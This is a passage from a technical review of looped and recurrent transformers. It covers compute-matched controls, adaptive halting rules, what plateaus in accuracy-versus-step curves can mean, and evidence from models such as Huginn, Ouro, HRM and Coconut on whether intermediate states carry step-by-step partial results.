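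A looped model can look much better when the comparison holds parameters constant but not computation. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 2.99 points on a set of benchmarks over an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped model did more computation per token. The paper also compares ways of using a fixed training budget without adding parameters, and finds it best to increase both the number of loops and the amount of data. So looping can be a good use of computation when memory is scarce, even if a larger model would do better.

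This evidence doesn't settle the question for reasoning, because predicting text depends heavily on stored knowledge, for which distinct parameters are useful. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between looped and ordinary models on maths word problems or simple reasoning tasks, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved. But Saunshi and colleagues' looped model beat its deeper control on short chains of assignments, which remains the best evidence that looping offers more than computation on such tasks.

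### Several independent runs with a vote

For written reasoning, a natural control is to divide the number of tokens used in one long run among several independent runs, which can't build on one another, and take the most common answer. If the long run does better than this vote, averaging out random errors can't explain its advantage. If the vote does as well or better, additional attempts alone may explain the gain from a longer run.

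Published comparisons disagree on whether parallel or sequential reasoning works better. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares independent attempts with attempts that can each draw on the previous ones. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, voting among independent attempts did better for all three models tested. In contrast, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that sequential reasoning won in 43 of 45 configurations. The largest gap was on the same AIME problems, where sequential reasoning scored 76.7 percent and the parallel method 30.0 percent. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) also reports that a model trained for long reasoning did significantly better with one sequential run of 256,000 tokens than with a vote among 16 runs of 16,000 tokens each.

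The length of each run probably matters a lot. If a problem takes 50,000 tokens to solve, runs of 16,000 tokens will mostly fail, and voting among them won't help. If 5,000 tokens are enough, extra length may add little, while a vote removes occasional slips. A fair test would therefore vary the number and length of runs while keeping total compute the same. If a single long run does better in that test, it has made use of its earlier steps, but this doesn't show that the model stops at the right time.

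### The same steps, assigned at random

A researcher can test whether a halting rule identifies hard inputs by recording how many steps the model takes on each input, then rerunning it with those step counts shuffled among the inputs. The total computation and the mix of short and long runs stay the same. If accuracy does not fall, the rule was not directing steps to the inputs that benefit from them.

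Salla and Stepputtis (2026) proved in *Learning When to Think* that recognising hard inputs can help. In their setting, easy inputs need one step and a fraction ε of inputs are hard and need K steps. A rule that gives each input exactly the steps it needs averages b = 1 + ε(K − 1) steps. If a hard input loses at least Δ(1 − d/K) when it gets only d steps, any rule that ignores the input and averages no more than b steps loses at least εΔ(1 − b/K). For example, if 20 percent of inputs need eight steps, b is 2.4 and the loss is at least 0.2 × 0.7 × Δ = 0.14Δ. The theorem assumes a rule that already knows which inputs are hard, so it doesn't show that a network can learn such a rule.

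They also trained adaptive models on 12 tasks, mostly simulated robotics and navigation, with up to eight steps per decision. The adaptive model beat the best fixed number of steps on seven tasks, tied on one and lost on four. On a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, it scored 0.4926 with about 3.5 steps on average. A model with eight fixed steps scored 0.4741, but one with four scored 0.4911, so choosing a better fixed number of steps removes almost all of the apparent benefit of adaptivity on this task.

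In another test, Salla and Stepputtis forced the trained model to stop after one step on the decisions where it normally took the most steps. Over nine tasks, this lowered the score by 0.089 on average, compared with 0.043 when they cut short an equal number of random decisions. But cutting short the longest decisions also removes more steps. Once they matched the number of steps removed, the difference between targeted and random cuts shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. Targeted cuts still lowered the score more on seven of the 11 tasks where a comparison was possible, and on the other four the two kinds of cut had nearly the same effect.

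The model therefore seems to allocate its steps somewhat better than chance, but most of the original difference came from the amount of computation. A model can also depend on its steps without benefiting from adaptivity. On FourRooms, a navigation task, targeted cuts did more damage than random ones even though the adaptive model did worse than a fixed-step one. Salla and Stepputtis say that reshuffling the recorded step counts would further isolate the effect of allocation, but they leave that test to future work.

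A halting rule may also respond to something simpler than difficulty, such as whether the answer has stopped changing. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared halting rules for the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model on 8,517 multiple-choice questions. A trained rule had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained one that measured how much the answer probabilities had changed since the previous loop. The difference in loops saved was 0.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). A rule based on such changes can stop early on a hard question if the model settles quickly on a wrong answer.

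The comparison between the trained rule and Ouro's own exit gate depended on how Pagadala set the thresholds. Both methods had to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy of all four loops on development data. The trained rule saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loops than the gate when the upper confidence bound of the accuracy loss also had to be within that limit, but 2.2 points fewer when only the measured loss counted. The trained rule transferred poorly to Social IQa, a benchmark left out of its development, where it stopped early on most questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

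## What a plateau across step counts can mean

A step-count curve plots a model's accuracy against its number of steps. It plateaus where more steps leave accuracy almost unchanged, as Neumann and colleagues found on SNLI between four and twenty steps. They suspected that the dataset was the cause, but a plateau can also come from the model, its training or errors in the labels. The meaning of a plateau also depends on how the researchers produced the curve.

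### Three kinds of curve

Researchers can stop one trained model after different numbers of steps, train a separate model for each number of steps, or run one model for more steps than it used in training. A plateau means something different in each case, even though the graphs can look identical.

When researchers stop a single model at different points, a plateau means that this model's later steps no longer improve its score. The rise before the plateau can exaggerate the value of the earlier steps, as it probably did in the 2016 experiment. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of four layers. Each repetition is one recurrence, and in training the number of recurrences varied randomly around an average of 32. They also trained a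 control with the same design that used the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training text, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Huginn stopped after 1 recurrence (%) | Control trained with 1 pass (%) | Huginn with 32 recurrences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.0 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 54.1 | 73.2 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 29.2 | 37.3 | 48.8 |
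| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 9.0 |

On ARC-Easy, Huginn scores 19.6 points higher with 32 recurrences than with one. A control model that had learned to answer after one pass scores only 7.2 points below Huginn with 32 recurrences, so Huginn's own curve appears to overstate the benefit of the extra recurrences.

When a separate model is trained for each step count, a plateau means that training with more steps no longer improves the score on that test. The later steps of the longer models may still be essential. A model trained with 12 steps can spread across all 12 the work that another model finishes in four, and it would then fail if stopped after four.

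When a model runs past its training depth, a plateau mostly shows that it can keep an answer it already has. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers the rules of a simple machine that changes state with every input symbol, then 32 symbols, and asked for the machine's final state and last output. The models trained with one loop per symbol, and each loop worked out the result for one more symbol. Models trained only on the final result got every test sequence right at loop 32, but their accuracy fell to 60.8 percent at loop 33 and 22.3 percent at loop 64.

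Zhou and colleagues then changed only which result training checked at the final loop, replacing the last result in each sequence with a randomly chosen one. The model works out the fifth symbol's result at loop 5, so it now had to keep that result for 27 more loops. These models were also perfect at loop 32, and they still got 99.8 percent right at loop 64. Both groups solved the problem equally well at the training depth, so the difference in what training required explains why the first group collapsed and the second plateaued.

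### Causes of a plateau

Six causes can flatten a curve, and each predicts something that researchers can check:

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The items need few steps | Accuracy is high, and longer problems of the same kind move the plateau to a later step |
| A shortcut answers the items at once | A partial-input baseline scores well, and the curve keeps rising on items without the shortcut |
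| The state has stopped changing | Successive internal states are nearly identical |
| The model cannot use more steps | The curve is flat even on problems where other models improve with more steps |
| Label errors cap the score | Different models disagree with the same labels, and human reviewers side with the models |
| Gains and losses cancel | Many individual answers switch between right and wrong while the average stays put |

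One of Huginn's failed training runs is a clear case of a model that could not use more steps. It predicted text equally well with one recurrence and with 32. Geiping and colleagues found that the model had learned early in training not to use the state that each recurrence passes to the next. After they changed the network's normalisation and lowered the learning rate, the next run improved with more recurrences, so the text had not caused the plateau.

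Accuracy can also stay flat across step counts because a model gives nearly the same answer to every question. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, ran the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model on 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. It answered yes to all but two questions at three and four loops, and to all of them at 12. Its accuracy at those loop counts was therefore almost exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.

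Label errors can explain a plateau only near the maximum score they allow. Suppose 5 percent of a test's labels are wrong and the model's mistakes never match them, so the maximum score is 95 percent. A model that is right on 90 percent of the items then scores 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent, and one that is right on 98 percent scores 93.1 percent. The label errors shrink the gain only from 8 points to 7.6. RoBERTa scores 91 percent on SNLI, so label errors are unlikely to explain a plateau near 82 percent.

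A model's state and its answer do not necessarily stop changing at the same step. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models and counted a token's state as settled if its last updates were less than a quarter the size of its first. Huginn's states settled for at least 98 percent of tokens, but its leading prediction changed about 1.5 times per token across the loops. In the smaller base Ouro model, states settled for only 10 to 19 percent of tokens, although most answer tokens already had their final prediction after the first loop.

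A model may still have computation to do after its answer is correct and has stopped changing. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state at the loop where its result first appeared, accuracy on the whole problem fell from 100 to 4.1 percent, even in models that kept their answers well. Freezing the states four loops later did not reduce accuracy. Later positions apparently needed something from those states that was not yet there when the result first appeared.

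### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a test has 700 easy items and 300 hard ones, and a model does the following:

| Items | Number | Right after 4 steps | Right after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 660 | 620 |
| Hard | 300 | 140 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

The overall curve is flat at 80 percent, but on balance the extra steps fix 40 hard items and spoil 40 easy ones. A halting rule that took four steps on the easy items and eight on the hard ones would get 660 + 180 = 840 right, up from 800. Adaptive computation could therefore raise accuracy here even though the overall curve is flat.

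A halting rule can capture the benefit only if something in the input or the state shows which items need more steps. If the same number of answers flipped at random, using the labels to pick the better of the two answers would also raise the score, but no halting rule could achieve that gain. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for 3 to 11 percent of the tokens in their prompts, some loop predicted the next token correctly but the last loop did not. A majority vote over the loops was never better than the best single loop, so voting did not recover those answers.

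Guo and colleagues measured how one extra loop changed a model's support for the right answer to each HellaSwag question, with support defined as the logarithm of that answer's probability among the options. For Huginn, going from 19 to 20 loops raised average support by only 0.0003. Support fell on 4,695 of the 10,042 questions and rose on the rest. For the larger Ouro model, going from four loops to five raised average support by 0.0015, but support fell on 4,719 questions.

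Most of these changes are probably too small to change the chosen answer, so the numbers overstate how much changes while accuracy stays flat. Support and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. On a set of 1,000 HellaSwag questions, a fifth loop lowered the smaller Ouro model's average support but raised its accuracy from 68.4 to 69.2 percent. One measure may therefore plateau while the other is still changing.

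### Right answers that more steps make wrong

If losses outnumber gains, the curve falls. This often happens past the training depth, as it did with the early maze and prefix-sum networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that the GSM8K score of a looped language model with standard fine-tuning dropped by 77.2 percent when the model ran past its training depth. The paper attributes the drop to an oversized first update and random drift in later ones, and a method that controls both cut the drop to 0.8 percent. The decline can also be slow. According to *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), a version of the recursive model TRM solved 62.2 percent of a set of hard Sudokus after 468 layers and 58.1 percent after 1,872.

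Whether performance levels off or falls with more loops seems to depend on the loop's design. Ouro receives the prompt once and then carries it in its state, so a bad update can damage its only copy. Huginn receives the prompt again at every recurrence, much as Bansal and colleagues fed the original problem back into their networks. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the three models that receive the prompt repeatedly improved and then levelled off. The base Ouro models did best at three or four loops, close to the four used in training, and did worse at six.

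However, the models that reread the prompt were also trained with a random number of loops, which may help by itself. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of training loops between 32 and 40 instead of fixing it at 36, accuracy at loop 64 rose from 30.0 to 85.6 percent. Comparing Ouro with Huginn therefore can't separate the effect of rereading the prompt from that of training with a random number of loops.

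Two Ouro models with extra training in reasoning performed best after one or two loops on most datasets. In the smaller one, later loops changed 9.1 percent of first guesses from right to wrong and 7.0 percent from wrong to right. These figures measure how well the model predicts the next token of the prompt, so they are not evidence that later loops made its solutions worse. The extra training was for writing reasoning, and it may have made the later loops better at that but worse at predicting the text of questions.

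Some harmful updates go in a useful direction but too far. Guo and colleagues found that in 1.4 to 49.2 percent of harmful updates, depending on the model and task, the first small part of the update increased support for the right answer and the rest undid the gain. Applying only a quarter of the update gave a net gain in 72 to 83 percent of these cases across four settings. Their method for identifying such updates needs the right answer, so it explains the losses but cannot yet be used to prevent them. An update's size poorly predicted whether it helped.

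### Four steps or twelve on CLEVR

*Learning Dynamics of Attention* (Kim and Lee, 2019) provides one of the cleaner curves from separately trained models. It uses CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated pictures, and the MAC network, both of which Eyzaguirre and Soto later used to test adaptive halting. At each step, MAC attends to some words of the question and then to part of the picture. Kim and Lee also built DAFT MAC, a version whose attention to the words changes gradually from one step to the next. They trained both versions with various step counts between 2 and 30, five times per setting.

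The original MAC's best published accuracy was 98.9 percent, with 12 steps, and DAFT MAC matched it with four. The saving was smaller in the DAFT paper's own runs, where the original scored 98.6 percent with four steps, 0.3 points behind DAFT MAC, and both reached 99.0 percent with eight. More than eight steps made practically no difference to either.

Kim and Lee inferred that four steps are enough for CLEVR. The accuracy curve alone is weak evidence for this, because a model at 98.9 percent has little room to improve. They also added up how much each model's attention to the question shifted from step to step, which is more informative. In MAC, the total grew with the number of steps, although accuracy had stopped rising. In DAFT MAC, it stayed about the same, as though the longer versions were spreading the same few shifts over more steps.

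How many steps are enough depends on the model and the type of question. Cutting the number of steps from four to two lowered accuracy on questions about an object's attributes by 0.3 points in DAFT MAC and 2.1 in MAC, while accuracy dropped significantly on the other types. The picture can also make a step unnecessary. Finding the colour of the cube nearest to the cylinder normally takes two steps, but if every cube is brown, the model can skip finding the cylinder. This is valid reasoning for that picture, but a model that always skipped that step would fail on pictures with cubes of different colours.

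Their results on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, show why the height of a plateau matters. Accuracy was again about the same for every number of steps, and they concluded that roughly two steps were enough. But accuracy was only about 54 percent, so the flat curve cannot mean that two steps solve the questions. The network may have failed to recognise objects in the photographs or been unable to use more steps. Either problem would leave the curve flat even if many questions needed longer reasoning.

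### One model with several plateaus

Huginn's accuracy levels off at different depths on different tasks. Geiping and colleagues report that it gets close to its best HellaSwag score with eight recurrences, but keeps improving beyond that on GSM8K and a programming benchmark. They conclude that easier tasks need less computation. Since the model uses the same weights on every task, the early plateau on HellaSwag can't be explained by a general inability to use more than eight recurrences.

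The HellaSwag result is less certain than it looks, because scores in a table in the same paper keep rising, from 45.1 percent at eight recurrences to 48.7 at 16 and 65.2 at 32. The rows for fewer recurrences may use a different scoring rule, since OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice test, shows a similar jump between 16 and 32. Guo and colleagues also found a different order of tasks when they measured Huginn's support for the right answer, which peaked at 16 recurrences on GSM8K and at 32 on HellaSwag. They scored a supplied solution to each maths problem instead of letting the model write its own, so both findings can be correct. But a ranking of tasks by difficulty should not depend so much on the measure.

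Varying the prompt while keeping the questions fixed gives better evidence. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 recurrences without examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This fits the idea that extra recurrences let the model use more of the information in the prompt. Saunshi and colleagues similarly found that looping helped most when the answer depended on the prompt. The questions alone therefore don't explain the plateau without examples. The plateau at 32 may have a different cause, since the model was trained with an average of 32 recurrences.

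### Flat on familiar problems, rising on new ones

A plateau on an ordinary test set can hide gains on other problems. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers with different numbers of loops on a four-move version of the chain task that Saunshi and colleagues used. In this task, the model jumps from place to place in a string of letters. Xue and colleagues used problems in which the four positions the model should visit add up to an even number for training and the in-distribution test, and problems with an odd sum for the out-of-distribution test.

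In-distribution accuracy reached almost 100 percent with about two loops, but out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising until about 44. Someone who looked only at the in-distribution test would have stopped at two loops and missed most of the benefit.

The task requires only four moves, so the model can't need 44 loops just to have enough sequential steps. The additional loops must have changed which solution it learned. The even sums offer a possible shortcut. Any three of the positions determine whether the fourth is odd or even, so a model that has found three can eliminate about half of the candidates for the fourth. On the out-of-distribution problems, the same rule eliminates the correct candidates.

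Xue and colleagues found a similar split in written reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the roots of polynomials. The limit on response length ranged from 128 to 4,096 tokens across training runs. They then tested the model on new polynomials and, for an out-of-distribution test, on expressions that mix several arithmetic operations. Accuracy on polynomials peaked at a training limit of 256 tokens and fell slightly at higher limits, while accuracy on the mixed expressions rose steadily as the limit increased.

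A model trained with a higher token limit would normally also write more at test time, which could explain its advantage. Xue and colleagues therefore repeated the test, allowing every model 4,096 tokens, and found the same pattern, so the difference came from training. During training with limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose just as the responses suddenly became shorter. Those models had learned to give answers with little written working. With the limit of 4,096, the responses grew longer throughout training.

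Training with a short limit may have taught the model to stop writing out its working, which the original model could already do. That would lower its score on mixed arithmetic even if the polynomial training had taught the other models nothing about arithmetic. The results therefore do not necessarily mean that the longer limit taught a more general method. In either case, the polynomial score alone did not show the difference between the models.

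### Why more repetition could favour a general solution

Xue and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations. One is that repetition constrains what a model can learn. Suppose a model must learn to turn A into B, B into C and C into A, but never sees C as an input in training. If it can learn any lookup table and uses the table once, it may turn C into anything. If it has to use the same table twice in a row, only the table that sends A to C, C to B and B to A fits the training examples. Using that table twice correctly turns C into A.

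More repetition is not always better, because no table gives the right rule when used three times. But Xue and colleagues prove that in suitable larger versions of the problem, most sufficiently high repetition counts rule out every rule except the correct one. With 2,311 items in the cycle, at least three quarters of those counts do so.

Their other explanation treats the model's output as the sum of a structured part and a shortcut part. The structured part works about equally well on familiar and new problems, but it may need many steps to become accurate. The shortcut part can fit the training problems immediately but helps little on new ones. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the size of each part.

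The error on familiar problems can then be no higher than the best penalised error that the shortcut part could achieve alone. The error on new problems depends on the structured part. If ε is the lowest error that the structured part can reach on the training distribution with a given number of steps, and ρ is the penalty for reaching it, then:

C₁ × ε ≤ error on new problems ≤ C₂ × (ε + ρ)

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The shortcut can make the error on familiar problems small from the beginning, while the error on new problems falls only as the structured part improves.

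In the numerical example, the input is eight numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is twice the second number. The structured part can multiply that number by at most 1.1 per step, so it needs eight steps to reach 2 (1.1⁸ = 2.14). The shortcut part is a lookup table for the 128 training inputs, none of which appear among the new inputs. The squared error on training inputs is below 0.006 for any number of steps. On new inputs, it is at least (2 − 1.1)² = 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more.

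Training abandons the table because, once multiplication can produce the answer, it incurs a much smaller penalty. A table that stores 2 or −2 for all 128 inputs has a size of 128 × 2² = 512, while the multiplier needed with eight steps has a size of about 1.2.

The upper bound is very loose. C₂ is 4,692 in this example, so with seven steps the bound only guarantees an error below about 12, while always answering zero would give an error of 4. The theorem shows that a plateau on familiar problems can coexist with large gains on new ones, but it does not predict how quickly those gains arrive in a real network. Xue and colleagues do not claim that the effect is universal. They point out that some shortcuts may survive repetition with little penalty, in which case longer training-time reasoning might not help on new problems.

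### Sudden jumps on single Sudokus

A smooth average curve can also be misleading. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), one of the recursive models that Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained. HRM solves 54.5 percent of the very hard Sudokus in their test set. Its average error across these puzzles falls smoothly with every step, as though each step refined the answer a little.

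On a single puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, then stays flat for many steps, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. The average across puzzles is smooth because these sudden drops happen at different steps. If five puzzles in a hundred go from unsolved to solved at each step, average accuracy rises by five percentage points per step, although no single puzzle improves steadily.

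Ren and Liu plotted the path of HRM's internal state in two dimensions and sorted the paths by eye into four types. On some puzzles the state reaches the solution within a few steps, and on others it lingers near one point before jumping to the solution. When HRM fails, the state either wanders without settling or settles on a wrong answer. One puzzle they examined closely had two points where the state could come to rest, one right and one wrong. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two steps when they started it nearer the right point, but when they started it nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for a long time or for good. A plateau on a single puzzle may therefore end in sudden success, or it may last however many steps the model takes.

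HRM also changed correct answers to very easy puzzles. When only one row was blank, it often filled the row in correctly within two steps, but it kept the solution only about 75 percent of the time. It sometimes failed even when a single cell was blank. It had been trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9 percent.

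Ren and Liu argue that HRM resembles a guesser more than a reasoner, because most of its steps make no visible progress and it does much better with several attempts. When they gave HRM nine extra versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a vote, accuracy rose from 54.5 to 73.2 percent. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data and voting among ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9 percent. They think the number of attempts would matter less to a careful reasoner.

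"Guessing" is too strong a word for this. There are about 3.5 billion ways to fill ten blank cells, so a model that solves more than half of a set of new, very hard puzzles must be using the rules in some form. Sudden success is also normal in Sudoku, where one correct digit in a difficult cell can settle many others. Extra attempts help any solver that makes occasional mistakes, even a careful one.

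The relabelling result is a more serious problem for HRM than the jumps. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku changes nothing about how to solve it, but HRM solved some puzzles under one labelling and not under another. HRM therefore only partly meets the definition of inference used so far. Its answers change correctly with many new puzzles, but they also depend on the labelling, which should not matter. HRM behaves more like a search that sometimes gets stuck than like guessing or sound reasoning.

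## Whether step counts and intermediate states reveal inference

Accuracy alone could not show whether HRM was reasoning or guessing, so some researchers check whether a model takes more steps on harder inputs and whether its internal states contain the partial results of a step-by-step solution. Both are signs of inference, but a model can show either one without having learned a general method.

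### More steps on harder problems

Nobody can say exactly how much computation a question in plain language needs. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, therefore relied mainly on artificial tasks whose difficulty they could set:

- In the arithmetic task, the model evaluates an expression with L operators and gives the remainder after division by 23. This takes L operations, and L ran from 3 to 16 in training.
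- In the dependency task, the model receives a network of N items, some of which depend on others, and lists everything that one of them depends on. The work grows roughly in line with N, which ran from 3 to 30 in training.
- CLRS-Text is a set of textbook problems, such as sorting a list or finding a pattern in a string. The difficulty is the size of the input, and the training data include only some sizes.

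Their looped model chooses the number of passes through its repeated block separately for each token, up to 14 on the arithmetic task and 6 on the others. They compared two ways of choosing this number. The early decider is a small network that fixes it using the token's state before the first pass. The online decider works like Ouro's exit gate, checking after every pass whether to stop, with a threshold of 0.5. Training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty that favoured fewer passes, and it gave the model no information about difficulty.

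Both deciders still learned to use more passes on harder problems, and the models solved about 94 percent of the arithmetic problems and all of the dependency problems. The online decider used fewer passes than the early one on both tasks. During training, the models first used close to the maximum number of passes, then used fewer without losing accuracy. The penalty may explain why harder problems got more passes, since a model can give up more passes on an easy problem before it starts making mistakes.

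On CLRS-Text, the number of passes tended to rise with input size, but accuracy fell sharply at sizes absent from the training data, even those between two trained sizes. It was as if a model that could sort 8 or 12 numbers failed on 10. The limit on passes probably does not explain the drop, because larger inputs of a trained size had the same limit. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned separate solutions for particular sizes rather than a general method.

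They also tested arithmetic expressions with more than 16 operators and added two controls: a looped model with a fixed number of passes and an ordinary transformer with separate layers. All four models were nearly perfect up to 16 operators and much worse beyond that. The online decider did better on these longer expressions than the early decider or the fixed looped model, but its accuracy on the longest ones was still low.

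### What the deciders respond to

Larger problems usually have longer inputs, so a decider that only measured length would also give harder problems more passes. Moosa and colleagues ran a regression on the dependency task to find out what the deciders were responding to. The regression predicts the number of passes for each item in the answer from four features, controlling for network size.

One feature describes the network's structure by counting the other items in the answer that depend directly on this one. The other three describe the progress of a standard search algorithm: how deep the search was when it reached the item, how many items are ready to list because the answer already contains everything they depend on, and how many more this item makes ready. The table gives each feature's coefficient, followed in brackets by the percentage points of explained variance lost when the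 regression omits that feature.

| Feature | Early decider | Online decider |
|---|---|---|
| Items that depend directly on this one | +0.134 (3.5) | +0.168 (2.9) |
| Depth of the search | −0.005 (under 0.5) | +0.302 (5.1) |
| Items ready to list | +0.047 (0.6) | +0.171 (3.6) |
| Items that this one makes ready | −0.079 (0.5) | −0.286 (3.7) |

The early decider responded mostly to network size, then to structure. The online decider was more sensitive to the three search features. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the early decider relies on a statistical link between structure and difficulty, while the online decider tracks the algorithm's progress. This is plausible because only the online decider receives the results of earlier passes. However, the online decider also responded to structure, and a correlation with search depth does not prove that the model runs that search.

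The early decider can also respond to more than surface structure. The arithmetic task puts each operator before its operands, so (3 × 4) + (9 − 2) becomes + × 3 4 − 9 2. When the model reaches the minus sign, it has read × 3 4 and could work out 12, but at the multiplication sign it has nothing to calculate. A formula that Moosa and colleagues fitted to the early decider's choices gives about 5.0 passes for the minus sign and 1.4 for the multiplication sign. The model seems to calculate as it reads, but it failed on expressions longer than those in its training data.

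### The same deciders on word problems

Moosa and colleagues then added the deciders to a looped Llama model with up to eight passes, and trained it further on about five billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems generated from templates. It has a main version and two harder ones, which add one or two clauses to each problem:

| Version | Eight passes on every token: accuracy (%) | Early decider: accuracy (%) / average passes | Online decider: accuracy (%) / average passes |
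|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.3 | 45.7 / 6.1 | 43.7 / 4.1 |
| One extra clause | 23.5 | 24.1 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 4.1 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8 | 5.8 / 6.0 | 5.1 / 4.0 |

The early decider's average number of passes stayed near 6 while its accuracy fell from 45.7 to 5.8 percent. The online decider did not use more passes on the harder versions either. The link between passes and difficulty on the artificial tasks did not carry over to these problems, at least for this measure of difficulty.

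The model may still have made inferences when it was right. The fixed model also scored only 5.8 percent on the hardest version, so the two extra passes per token would probably not have helped, and training the decider to save passes would not have rewarded using them. The figures are averages per token, so they would not capture any extra work done by writing a longer answer.

When a model uses more passes on harder inputs, something in the input or the model's state must predict how many passes are useful. This is still weak evidence of inference, because the CLRS-Text models used more passes on larger inputs but failed at new sizes. Inference also doesn't require a variable number of steps, since a model could run a general procedure for the same number of steps on every input. To test the separate question of whether the allocation improves accuracy, researchers can assign the same step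 counts to inputs at random.

### Longer sums, solved digit by digit

In *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that more steps and better generalisation went together. They trained one-layer looped transformers to add two numbers. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first, so that the model produced the answer in the order in which a person carries digits. A learned halting rule set the number of loops for each token.

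Models trained on numbers of up to 10, 20 and 40 digits stayed above 99 percent accuracy on numbers of up to 13, 34 and 72 digits, respectively. The number of loops grew with the length of the answer, even beyond the training range.

A control that used 40 loops for every token learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits but did much worse on 21 to 30 digits. This suggests that adaptive halting helped the model generalise, but the control was a single run and also differed in its training. The halting method trains the model on its answers at every loop where it might stop, weighted by the probability of stopping there. The control had no such training, which might explain the difference instead.

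Ibrahimli and colleagues also examined the internal states of a model trained on up to 20 digits. The later a digit came in the answer, the more loops it took before the correct digit was readable from the state. The state changed most around that loop, and the probability of halting rose soon afterwards. The model therefore seems to work through the answer one digit at a time, like a person adding by hand.

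The order of the partial results matches a known algorithm, and the model also solves longer problems, which together are better evidence of inference than the step counts alone. But the researchers only observed the intermediate states, and they acknowledge that they would need to intervene on them to show that this sequence is necessary. They also point out that writing the last digit first makes the task easier.

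### Looking for partial results

Partial results have been harder to find in the looped language model Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for them with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate state and ranks tokens by their resulting scores. If Huginn solves 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should rise in the ranking first and 7 later.

Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 recurrences and averaged the rankings of the intermediate and final results over 67 questions that it had answered correctly. Both rankings rose quickly in the first few recurrences, with no clear delay between them. The final result generally ranked higher than the intermediate one, although the two changed places around the sixth recurrence in most examples.

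Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but their test was not very sensitive. Huginn got only 19 percent of the full set of questions right, and all 67 selected answers were single digits, so some may have been lucky guesses with no intermediate result to find. The results also depended heavily on how the states were read. The logit lens turned one state into words such as "unity" and "friendships", while passing the same state through the model's last two layers before decoding it gave digits. The researchers used the more readable states for each method, but they acknowledge that both methods could have missed subtler reasoning.

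Huginn's scores also suggest that it gains little from reasoning internally. When it had to answer GSM8K questions immediately, its accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 recurrences to 4.9 percent with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning it scored at least 24.9 percent.

Coconut's partial results are easier to read. Swapping its latent tokens between questions barely changed its scores on MMLU, but it does depend on them for grade-school maths. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched those tokens for complete solutions. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, so a solution computes 30 and 40, then adds them to get 70. The search starts from 70, looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten candidates at earlier positions, then looks for the numbers that produced them.

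Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found a correct solution for 93 percent of the problems that Coconut got right and 36 percent of those it got wrong. As a control, they searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one of them only 7 percent of the time. However, the search could also use numbers from the question, which helps it find the real solution more than a solution to another problem. Without those numbers, it found a correct solution for 65 percent of the problems that Coconut got right. With them, the rate fell from 99 percent for two-step solutions to 38 percent for five-step solutions.

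Being able to read a partial result from a model's intermediate state doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some of the best such experiments come from work on meaningless tokens.

### Meaningless tokens in place of reasoning

Written reasoning could help a language model by recording partial results for later use and by allowing more computation before it answers. A filler-token control separates these effects by replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens, such as dots. Hao and colleagues used pause tokens for the same purpose in their tests of Coconut.

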